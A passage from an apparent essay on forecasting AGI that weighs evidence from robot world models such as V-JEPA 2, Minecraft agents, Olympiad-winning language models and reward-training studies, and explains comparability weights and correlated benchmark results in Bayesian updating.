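4. What breaks when the conditions become less convenient? MaNa's win over the version with a restricted view is an example. Failures like this help a forecaster tell whether a system has the ability that the task was supposed to test.

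The more help people gave a system, the more easily a sceptic can say she expected it to succeed, and the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1. She will find it harder to explain a recipe that works unchanged on very different tasks.

### Robots, diamonds and world models

The evidence for world models is now roughly where the evidence for game-playing programs was a decade ago. World models have produced impressive results on small sets of tasks, and researchers disagree about how far the methods will generalize.

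For *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder described earlier on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It samples many possible movements, predicts the representation each would produce, and narrows the search towards those closest to the representation of the goal picture. It makes the first movement and plans again.

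The team tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data. For comparison, they used Octo, a model that outputs movements directly after imitating recorded robot demonstrations. Each figure below is an average over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
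| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task, although Octo had started from more than a million recorded robot runs and V-JEPA 2 had used only 23,000. That is good evidence that training on ordinary video can replace much of the practice on robots. But there were few trials, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Oddly, the robot picked up and placed the box 65% of the time but grasped it only 25% of the time in the simpler task, so the details of each set-up must have mattered a good deal.

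Human help explains part of the success. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the robot pictures of two intermediate goals as well as the final one, and it switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked. Assran and colleagues disclose this help and explain that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

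They also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, and Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. This fits LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is wasteful. However, this was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so someone with more practice might get better results.

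Dreamer 4 makes it harder to dismiss generative models. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how its world model learned to predict video of the game Minecraft, fast enough for a person to play inside the prediction in real time on a single graphics chip. The agent first learned to copy the actions in recorded play, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the actual game. It used a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI agent had needed, and it could learn from most of the video without a record of which keys the player had pressed.

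An earlier version of Dreamer had already found diamonds under different conditions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it started from scratch without human data and used its default settings, which is a good result on the second check. Every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. That took a great deal of practice, whereas Dreamer 4 learned from recordings and needed none. A person who has never played Minecraft needs a little of both. Because diamonds are so hard to get, being the first to find one is weak evidence of how reliably an agent can do it.

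Newer systems do better on some of the checks. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2. It learned from 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with about 6,700 hours of recorded actions, so a single network models many machines. It also works from a single goal picture, even for pick-and-place on a real arm, which removes one of the main kinds of help that V-JEPA 2 needed.

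Their most important result for a forecaster is about scale. They trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion adjustable weights and measured the error in their predictions. The error followed the formula

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and the researchers estimated all the other constants from the data. The formula predicted the quality of models well beyond the sizes used to fit it. Better predictions also went with better performance on robot tasks. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² calculations could move objects in tasks where heading straight for the goal doesn't work. On the real arm, the smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying.

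Amodei's main argument for language models is that they improve predictably with scale. World models for robots now seem to do so too, but Zholus and colleagues had to replace the V-JEPA 2 encoder with a later version before scaling worked.

Small changes to the design can also have large effects. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a system that represents a scene as separate objects. It succeeded in 86.1% of the paper's robot-arm tests, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. These figures can't be compared with those in the table above because the tasks were different. But a gap this wide suggests that the designs are still immature, and that a failure today may be due to a detail researchers will soon fix.

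The fourth check is still the hardest for world models to pass. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested three world models on steering a simulated walking robot through a maze. When the models planned each joint movement separately, they could reach goals one cell away, but their success rate at two cells was at most 1%. They did considerably better when they planned with learned skills, which each combine several movements, but success still fell from 71–90% at one cell to 3–11% at four. Four cells is a short distance, and many office tasks take hundreds of steps.

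Suppose a forecaster gives the world-model approach a 20% chance of being sufficient for AGI, and thinks that predictable scaling on robot tasks had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the approach is sufficient and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so observing this scaling raises her estimate to 27%. The cup and box results justify a smaller update, because many people who doubt that world models lead to AGI would still have expected a robot to move a cup towards a picture. Far fewer of them would have expected one network to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen for an hour after hearing a single spoken instruction.

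## What a general system's success shows

A forecaster can see whether a general system's training recipe works on different tasks, because one trained network writes code, translates letters and answers questions about tax. With a Go program, she has to guess whether the recipe would work on anything else. AGI has to do most kinds of cognitive work, so breadth seems more directly relevant to it than great skill at a single task.

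A system can be broad without being intelligent. A search engine returns useful pages on almost any subject, but people wrote those pages, so nobody thinks the search engine is intelligent. Language models learn from much the same pages, so how much their breadth counts as evidence depends on whether it comes from the way they learn or from the people who wrote the pages.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

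This became a practical question in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. It was much like GPT-2 but had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word and get the French for it, even though OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text. GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability to pick up a task from the prompt. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not on others.

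The writer Gwern Branwen explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* how next-word prediction could lead to this. A small network relies on shortcuts, such as memorising common sums. The internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so a large network eventually does better by learning to add. Text is also full of tasks that vary slightly from one document to the next. There are too many to learn separately, so the network learns to work out what the current document requires. Gwern called this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

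His scaling hypothesis is that intelligence needs only simple units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a huge scale. He had expected the gains from size to fade by about 100 billion weights, but GPT-3's performance stayed on the predicted curve. Training GPT-3 took only about twice the computing power that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on Yudkowsky's MIRI essay that many of its points about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. An off-the-shelf transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten more specialised programs, and a year later it became much better just from being made larger. He was less sure that one project was far ahead of the others, because GPT-3 fell short of the best existing results on many tasks. A year after the comment, he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years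 ahead of everyone else.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, GPT-3 learned nearly everything from text written by people. Another commenter had argued in 2017 that any general AI would have to learn mostly from human testimony, because a program can work out Go from the rules, but nobody can deduce facts about China without hearing or reading what other people say. GPT-3 therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that simple methods can achieve a lot, and it also fits Hanson's view that AGI will need a huge stock of accumulated knowledge.

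### Ngo's comparison with Deep Blue

Richard Ngo drew a more pessimistic lesson from GPT-3 soon after its release. Deep Blue had beaten the best chess players without general intelligence, which people once thought a machine would need to do so. GPT-3 did well at language, arguably without being able to reason. Ngo considered this the same type of evidence, though significantly weaker, and took it to suggest that training a system to predict text would not be enough to produce general intelligence.

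One researcher replied that the transformer was at fault, and a better design could become an AGI by training on the same text. Ngo thought that what a model learns depends more on its training environment than on its design. Another researcher agreed, but warned that nobody yet knew whether a larger transformer trained on text would learn to reason.

The warning was justified. Later language models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote proofs for Olympiad problems, so the claim that they can't reason at all is no longer plausible. But Ngo's conclusion was about text prediction, and the biggest gains in reasoning, including those on the ARC puzzles, came after developers added reward training. His premise doesn't hold for today's systems, though he could still be right that text prediction alone isn't enough.

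His argument applies to any task a system can master without general intelligence. Mastering a hundred such tasks is better evidence than mastering one, but not if the same shortcut works for all of them. For a language model, the obvious shortcut is to use what people have already written about each task.

### Learned or inherited?

The GPT-3 project partly tested whether a system's breadth comes from its training data alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples to learn from. Breadth therefore also depends on the model's ability to learn what is in the text, since data alone should have made the smallest version about as broad as the largest.

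Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the data instead. They trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a story about animals in a zoo or one about teachers in a school. During pretraining, the models saw many problems in one setting and few or none in another. The researchers then gave the models reward training, split equally between the two settings.

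Reward training failed to transfer the models' skills to the rare setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even the hardest problems there, which took 20 steps, although the pretraining examples in that setting were the simplest kind, with only two steps.

In this experiment, the models' breadth came from pretraining. Reward training couldn't teach them to handle a setting that pretraining had left out, but it could build on even a small amount of pretraining on a setting. This result supports the language-model route for jobs people have written about and counts against it for jobs they haven't. The models had only 100 million weights and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the 1% threshold may be very different for a large model.

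Variety also matters when there is no human data. Gwern mentions game-playing agents that learned the hundreds of levels they trained on but got worse at others. Agents that trained on thousands of levels began to cope with ones they had never seen. This suggests experience-first learning could also produce broad systems, but its supporters would need a source of varied experience as rich as the internet.

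A forecaster can look for tasks on which inherited breadth wouldn't help much. One is a job that requires learning after deployment, such as the three months of bookkeeping described earlier. A model that relies mostly on what it inherited might start well but not improve. ARC-AGI-3's games also test learning after deployment, but over a much shorter time.

Another test is whether a system can go beyond its training data. If a model proves a theorem that no one had proved before, it can't have copied the proof. A new Olympiad problem is a weaker test, because it has a known solution and a talented teenager can solve it in a few hours.

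Physical skills are useful for a different reason. People rarely describe how hard to grip a wet glass, so a model trained only on text has little to learn these skills from.

### Robots and teenage drivers

LeCun often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed far more practice. He also says that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table without training, but no robot can. In his view, systems that pass law exams but can't do chores a child can do are missing something basic about how people learn.

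The best reply can be built from a paper that LeCun co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper discusses Moravec's paradox, which is that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. It attributes the paradox to evolution, which shaped people for the skills they needed to survive. If so, the teenager is a poor example of learning from scratch. Evolution prepared her brain for moving around, and she has spent some 16 years watching things move. Her 20 hours are more like the 62 hours of robot data that V-JEPA 2 needed after it had trained on a million hours of video.

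This reply explains the teenager's speed, but it doesn't show that a language model can get the same preparation from text. LeCun could say the reply supports his case for learning from video. If an AGI only has to do cognitive work, clumsy robots matter less than failures at desk jobs that require physical understanding, such as checking from photographs whether scaffolding is safe.

### Specialists and generalists at the Mathematical Olympiad

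Specialised and general systems have both attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. Their results are about as close as AI comes to a natural experiment comparing depth with breadth.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two leading mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Olympiad coordinators |
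| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Former medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Olympiad organisers |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Olympiad organisers |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

The 2024 systems were specialized. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that together they had solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, AlphaProof, which took its method from AlphaZero. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and learned from the attempts that passed. It solved three of the problems, including the hardest.

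AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) explains that the original AlphaGeometry trained on millions of synthetic theorems because so few human proofs existed in machine-checkable form.

In 2025, general models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google's result. Maginative (2025) reports that Gemini explored several approaches at once and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. The 2024 systems had taken two to three days. IT-Online adds that the coordinators graded Gemini by the same criteria as the students. OpenAI's model got the same score, and Willison (2025) noted that it solved the same five problems.

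Perfect scores followed in July 2026. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed 42 points, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Deedy Das, an investor, then reported the same score for four more models. But Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that the Olympiad officially graded only the two Chinese results. Das ran his own test and used AI agents to mark the answers.

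These results show that a general model can match or beat a specialist model in that model's own subject. They also rule out the view, reasonable before 2025, that only a system built around formal proof would be rigorous enough to win gold.

The results are much weaker evidence that breadth made the difference. The specialists and the generalists worked on different problems a year apart, and nobody gave them equal computing power. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that the two Chinese companies had not published enough detail for anyone to compare their models' size, computing power or number of attempts. Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics, also got full marks in Das's test, so specialists have not necessarily fallen behind.

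The two groups also overlapped, since AlphaProof and Deep Think both combined human text with reward for correct proofs, though in very different proportions. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal statements, which a system based on Gemini had translated from about a million ordinary problems. The specialist therefore depended on a general language model for its training material. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that Google prepared Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques, a collection of solved maths problems and hints about how to approach the Olympiad.

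### Dividing the credit

Advocates of language models and advocates of learning from experience can both cite Deep Think's medal as evidence for their approach. Researchers estimate how much each approach contributed by comparing a model before and after reward training.

Researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model can already solve a problem when given many attempts, reward training probably didn't create the ability.

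Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reward-trained models did better than their base versions on the first attempt but lost that lead when both were given many attempts. On one maths test, the base version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the reward-trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's working on 25 questions it seldom got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reward training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but often narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

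A later experiment gave a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29. Longer reward training produced a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find out where in an answer the improvement comes from. They ran a base model and its reward-trained version side by side on 120 problems from a hard American maths contest. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the reward-trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of tokens. To measure the effect, they calculated

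recovery = (score with borrowed tokens − base score) ÷ (reward-trained score − base score)

The base model got 10.0% right on a single attempt, the reward-trained model 19.3%, and the base model with borrowed tokens 18.4%. The borrowed tokens therefore recovered 8.4 of the 9.3 percentage points gained from reward training, or about 90%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as its reward-trained version always did, recovered 35%. But a fixed rule that made it write "Wait" at certain points cut its score to 4.5%, even though the reward-trained model often used the word when checking its work. The base model mostly lacked the ability to choose when to check its work and what to do next.

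Reward training deserves more than 4% of the credit, even though it supplied only 4% of the tokens, because its token choices changed everything that came after them, and answers became almost twice as long. Pass@k doesn't settle the matter in favour of pretraining either, because reliability also matters. An accountant who gets one tax return in a hundred right is useless, so training that makes her get every return right has done something important, even if she could sometimes do it before.

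There is also evidence that reward training can add new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training in stages that took a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of puzzles chosen to test this. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that the difficulty of the practice problems may explain why the studies disagree. They pretrained models on problems with two to ten steps. Reward training on those same problems made the models more reliable but didn't expand what they could solve in 128 attempts. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 steps expanded what they could solve, and it also helped with problems of 15 to 20 steps, which the base models almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were much too hard.

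Reward training thus seems to add abilities mainly at the edge of what a model can already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view, though it treats the debate as unresolved. If a base model never produces a correct answer, there is nothing to reward. But as the model improves, it can start to solve harder problems, so repeated rounds of training might take it a long way. Most of these experiments used small models and far less reward training than the leading companies can afford, so the results may understate what reward training can do.

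A forecaster can divide the credit for a particular ability by checking how often the base model shows it:

| Base model, given many attempts | After reward training | Where the credit belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Pretraining |
| Succeeds now and then | Usually succeeds | Pretraining for the ability, reward training for the reliability |
| Never succeeds | Usually succeeds | Mostly reward training, building on simpler skills from pretraining |

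A success like Deep Think's counts fully as evidence for the language-model route, because that route includes both stages. It counts much less for experience-first learning, because supporters of that approach claim that a system can do without most of the human data. The results in the last row help their case most, but even there the experience came after pretraining, and the experiment with the zoo and school stories suggests that the experience might have achieved little without pretraining.

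### The case against generality

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors think generality is the wrong goal. They build on LeCun's view that people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but an ordinary computer program can easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most possible problems interest no one. An AI that could do every human job would change the world whether or not it counted as general.

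Their case for specialists rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. They add that a system with limited resources will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks, and conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be handled by different AIs.

The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because real tasks have a lot in common. Learning to write a clear legal contract, for example, helps a person write a safety manual. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. The Olympiad results suggest that mathematics, code and ordinary language share a good deal, though protein folding and doing laundry probably share much less.

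They also repeat LeCun's argument against language models that errors build up exponentially as an answer gets longer. If each token has a probability e of being wrong and no mistake can be repaired, the chance that all n tokens are correct is (1 − e)^n. With one error per 1,000 tokens, a 3,000-token answer would be right 5% of the time and a 6,000-token answer 0.25%. But in the experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, reward training doubled the average answer length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500, and nearly doubled the share of correct answers. The longer answers gave the model room to check its work, which the formula doesn't account for.

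Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task they can do and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress towards it by how quickly a system learns new skills. Under this definition, a language model's many existing skills would count for little, and three months of bookkeeping would test it better than another exam.

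They favour world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. Since language models are pretrained this way too, only the preference for world models helps distinguish LeCun's approach from Amodei's. They don't insist on any one architecture, and they expect the best systems may combine several specialised modules.

A company might cover most office work with 300 specialist models and a program that sends each job to the right one. Some people would call that a single AGI and others wouldn't, and the specialists might have learned in different ways. A forecasting question about the first AGI should therefore specify whether such a collection counts and which approach would get the credit.

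## Comparing unlike results and avoiding double counting

A robot's success rate with cups, a program's record at Go and a language model's Olympiad marks have no common unit, so a forecaster can't add them up or use them to rank the approaches. Researchers have tried comparing systems by how they score relative to people, by how much practice or computing power they needed, and by indices that merge many tests. Each measure leaves something out, and even a good one doesn't show how many separate pieces of evidence the forecaster has or how much money went into producing them.

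### EfficientZero on three scales

EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, looks more or less impressive depending on the measure. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on only about two hours of play at each of 26 Atari games, with a separate network for each game.

MuZero learns its model of a game only from rewards, good moves and eventual outcomes, which provide little information in two hours of play. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained EfficientZero to predict the hidden state that it would compute from the next screen, an idea close to LeCun's JEPA. They trained it to predict the total reward over several moves instead of the reward for each one, because it is easier to predict that a Pong player will miss the ball than exactly when she will lose the point. Finally, they used its current network to reassess its old games.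 The first change mattered most, since removing it lowered the average score from 194% of the human level to 88%.

Those percentages come from a common way of comparing programs with people:

human-normalised score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. EfficientZero's mean was 194%, but its median was only 109%, and it beat the human at 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it scored 414 points against the human's 30.5, or 1,432%. Without Breakout, the mean would be about 145%. In Private Eye the human scored 69,571 and EfficientZero 97, or 0.1%. The human testers had practised for only two hours, and the set leaves out games in which the first points are very hard to find. A program can also beat people for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, as AlphaStar probably did through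 speed.

EfficientZero looks better on the amount of experience it needed. DQN, an earlier Atari program, reached a similar level after about 925 hours per game, roughly 500 times as much play. AlphaZero's 21 million practice games would take a professional who plays five a day about 11,500 years. But it is hard to say what counts as experience, and the totals depend on whether they include earlier learning, as with V-JEPA 2 and the teenage driver. A language model can pick up a new task from three examples in its prompt, but it has already read trillions of words. Someone playing an Atari game for the first time already knows what a ladder is for.

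Computing power is an imperfect measure, although it seems fairer because every approach uses it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) explain that raw figures are misleading even among language models, because developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient to make it cheaper to run. They corrected for this, but their figures still leave out reward training and the computation a model uses while answering. Most leading developers no longer publish their computing figures. When Pimpale and colleagues used computing power to predict language models' scores on six tests, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 when they used a summary of each model's other test scores.

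### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That result suggests that combining many tests may work better than relying on any single measure. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Overview* says the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, linking them through models that have been tested on several. If an old model was tested on A and B, and a new one on B and C, their scores on B make it possible to compare the difficulty of A and C.

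Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's capability C with a test's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

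The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A Go network or a robot's world model can't attempt most of the tests, so in practice the index compares language models with one another. It is useful for measuring how fast language models are improving, but it provides almost no evidence about whether another approach would do better.

The index's units are also less reliable than they look. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of a step depends on the assumptions in the statistical model. The underlying scores also depend on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 33% on a coding test in the simple set-up that Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62% in the best public one. Epoch AI calls its work "just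 an early attempt" and lists like-for-like scores among the things still to be built.

### How Christiano and Yudkowsky read the same paper

People can agree about every score and still disagree about what the scores mean. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed EfficientZero in November 2021, soon after the paper came out. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily in any area that many people were working on, and Yudkowsky expected bigger jumps. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, refuted Christiano's view in the part of AI research most relevant to AGI.

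EfficientZero's median score was about 2.6 times that of the previous best program, but Yudkowsky thought a ratio of scores meant little as a measure of the jump. He wanted to know how much more play the older methods would have needed to catch up. Nobody had run that experiment, but Gwern guessed that the version of MuZero designed to learn from less play would have needed about four times as much.

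Christiano was willing to believe the gain was fourfold or larger. He roughly estimated that earlier programs had cut the play needed by a factor of four one year and two the next, so he considered another factor of four fast but not shocking. MuZero had never held the record for learning quickly. A small academic group held it, and EfficientZero combined a version of that group's method for predicting hidden states with MuZero's search. He thought experts would have expected the combination to work. Few people had tried, because learning Atari games in two hours had almost no commercial value.

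Yudkowsky answered that AGI might also come from a line of research that few people had pursued. Christiano agreed that his own view depended on this being wrong. He expected far more people to be working on whatever led to AGI than were working on language models in 2021. He also said he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for getting robots to work.

They were arguing about the pace of progress, but a forecaster comparing approaches also has to decide how much a result from a small, neglected field tells her about AGI.

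### The comparability weight

Medical statisticians face a similar decision when an old trial only partly resembles a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the old trial, and a power of 1 treats its patients as if they had been in the new one. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets a power of 0.3 as counting 100 old patients as 30.

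A forecaster can treat a likelihood ratio in the same way:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

The exponent w is the comparability weight. She first estimates the likelihood ratio as if the test were a fair sample of the cognitive work that AGI has to do, then uses w to adjust for how much the test differs from that work. The ratios in earlier examples, such as 1.5 for the predictable scaling of robot world models, were already estimates about AGI, so applying w to them would discount them twice for the same weakness.

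Suppose she gives experience-first learning a 20% chance of being sufficient for AGI, or odds of 0.25. If Atari games were a fair sample of cognitive work, she would give EfficientZero's result a 60% chance if the approach is sufficient and 10% if it isn't, a ratio of 6. But the games are short, they keep score, and each one needs its own network, so she sets w at 0.3. The ratio shrinks to 6^0.3, or 1.71. Her new odds are 0.43, which is a probability of 30%. Other weights would have given other answers:

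| Comparability weight | Likelihood ratio after weighting | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 38% |
| 1 | 6 | 60% |

The choice of w can therefore matter more than the result. The same problem arises in statistics, as when Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the drug AZT in 183 people with inherited clotting disorders, using an older AZT trial with 823 participants. When the older trial had an average weight of 0.02, the data did not show whether the drug helped. With an average weight of 0.53, the benefit was just large enough to rule out zero. Someone who wanted AZT to look effective could have chosen a weight that made it look so. Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single setting, and *The Power Prior*, a later review they wrote with colleagues, recommends including both 0 and 1 among the values tried.

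There is a formula for the best weight, at least in medicine. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average:

w = d ÷ (2ND + d)

N is the number of old observations, d is the number of unknown quantities in the model, and D measures how much the old and new data differ. If half the patients recovered in the old setting and 57% recover in the new one, d is 1 and D is about 0.0099. With 1,000 old patients, the best weight is 0.048, so they count as 48. With 100,000, they count as only about 50. Collecting more results from the wrong setting soon adds very little. Similarly, a forecaster probably learns very little about an AI's ability to do bookkeeping from a hundredth Atari record.

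She can't use the formula directly, because nobody can measure how much Atari differs from the work of a system that doesn't exist yet. Even with real data, the right weight is hard to determine. *Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2023) examines a psychology experiment and a repeat of it that found exactly the same effect, and any weight from 0.12 to 1 was still plausible.

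The forecaster therefore has to justify the weight she gives each kind of test. The best argument for a higher weight is a track record of methods that did well on that kind of test and later did well at useful work. EfficientZero also did well on three simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, which counts slightly in its favour. A central role in working robots, the outcome that would have surprised Christiano, would count much more. Without a track record, she can compare the test with real jobs on how long the tasks last, how clear the goal is, and whether one network can do all of them.

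Comparability weights are easy to abuse. An admirer of Sutton could give EfficientZero 0.6 and the Olympiad medals 0.1, an admirer of Amodei could do the reverse, and both could offer respectable reasons. Setting the weight for each kind of test before the results come in helps, as does applying it to failures as well as successes. If a program's success at Atari gets 0.3, so should a rival program's failure at Atari. A forecaster should also avoid giving a few results full weight and ignoring the rest. Reznik finds that discounting all the old data gives better predictions than keeping part of it at full weight.

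### When ten results count as one

If five newspapers copy a story about a warehouse fire from the same agency, a reader who treats them as five witnesses will be far too confident. When applying Bayes' rule, a forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several results only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once she assumes the hypothesis is true, one result doesn't help her predict the next.

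Benchmark results often fail this condition. Suppose n results are equally noisy and each pair has a correlation of r. The random error in their average then has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times the variance of a single result. With m independent results, it would be 1 ÷ m times. Setting the two equal gives

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair count as 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2 independent results. A hundred count as about 1.25, and adding more cannot raise the total above 1.25.

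A correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores is realistic for language models. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.78 if there are ten equally correlated tests. This may be too high for a forecaster's purpose, because it comes from comparing strong models with weak ones, and some of that difference would disappear once the forecaster assumed a hypothesis about how capable models will become. But it suggests that ten good scores are mostly repeated evidence that the model is strong.

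Counting overlapping results as independent can make a forecaster far too confident. If each of the ten benchmarks has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying them gives 57.7, which moves a forecaster from 50% to 98%. If they count as only 1.2 results, the combined ratio is about 1.64 and her probability rises to only 62%. Applying a comparability weight of 0.3 as well reduces the ratio to 1.16 and her probability to 54%. The formula is only approximate when applied to likelihood ratios, but it is much more accurate than multiplying all ten.

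Results outside benchmarks can also be double counted. The six AI models with perfect marks at the 2026 Olympiad all solved the same six problems, and several had similar training, so their scores partly repeat the same evidence. The successes of AlphaZero, MuZero and EfficientZero also overlap as evidence, because each later system built on the one before it. The ECI combines benchmark scores, so someone who updates on a rise in the ECI and then on those benchmarks counts the same results twice.

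Two results with a correlation of only 0.1 count as 1.8 independent results, which is more than the ten benchmarks combined. A forecaster therefore learns more from one good exam score and one month of competent office work than from many more exam scores, even though exam scores are easier to compare with each other than with office work.

### Money, luck and the number of attempts

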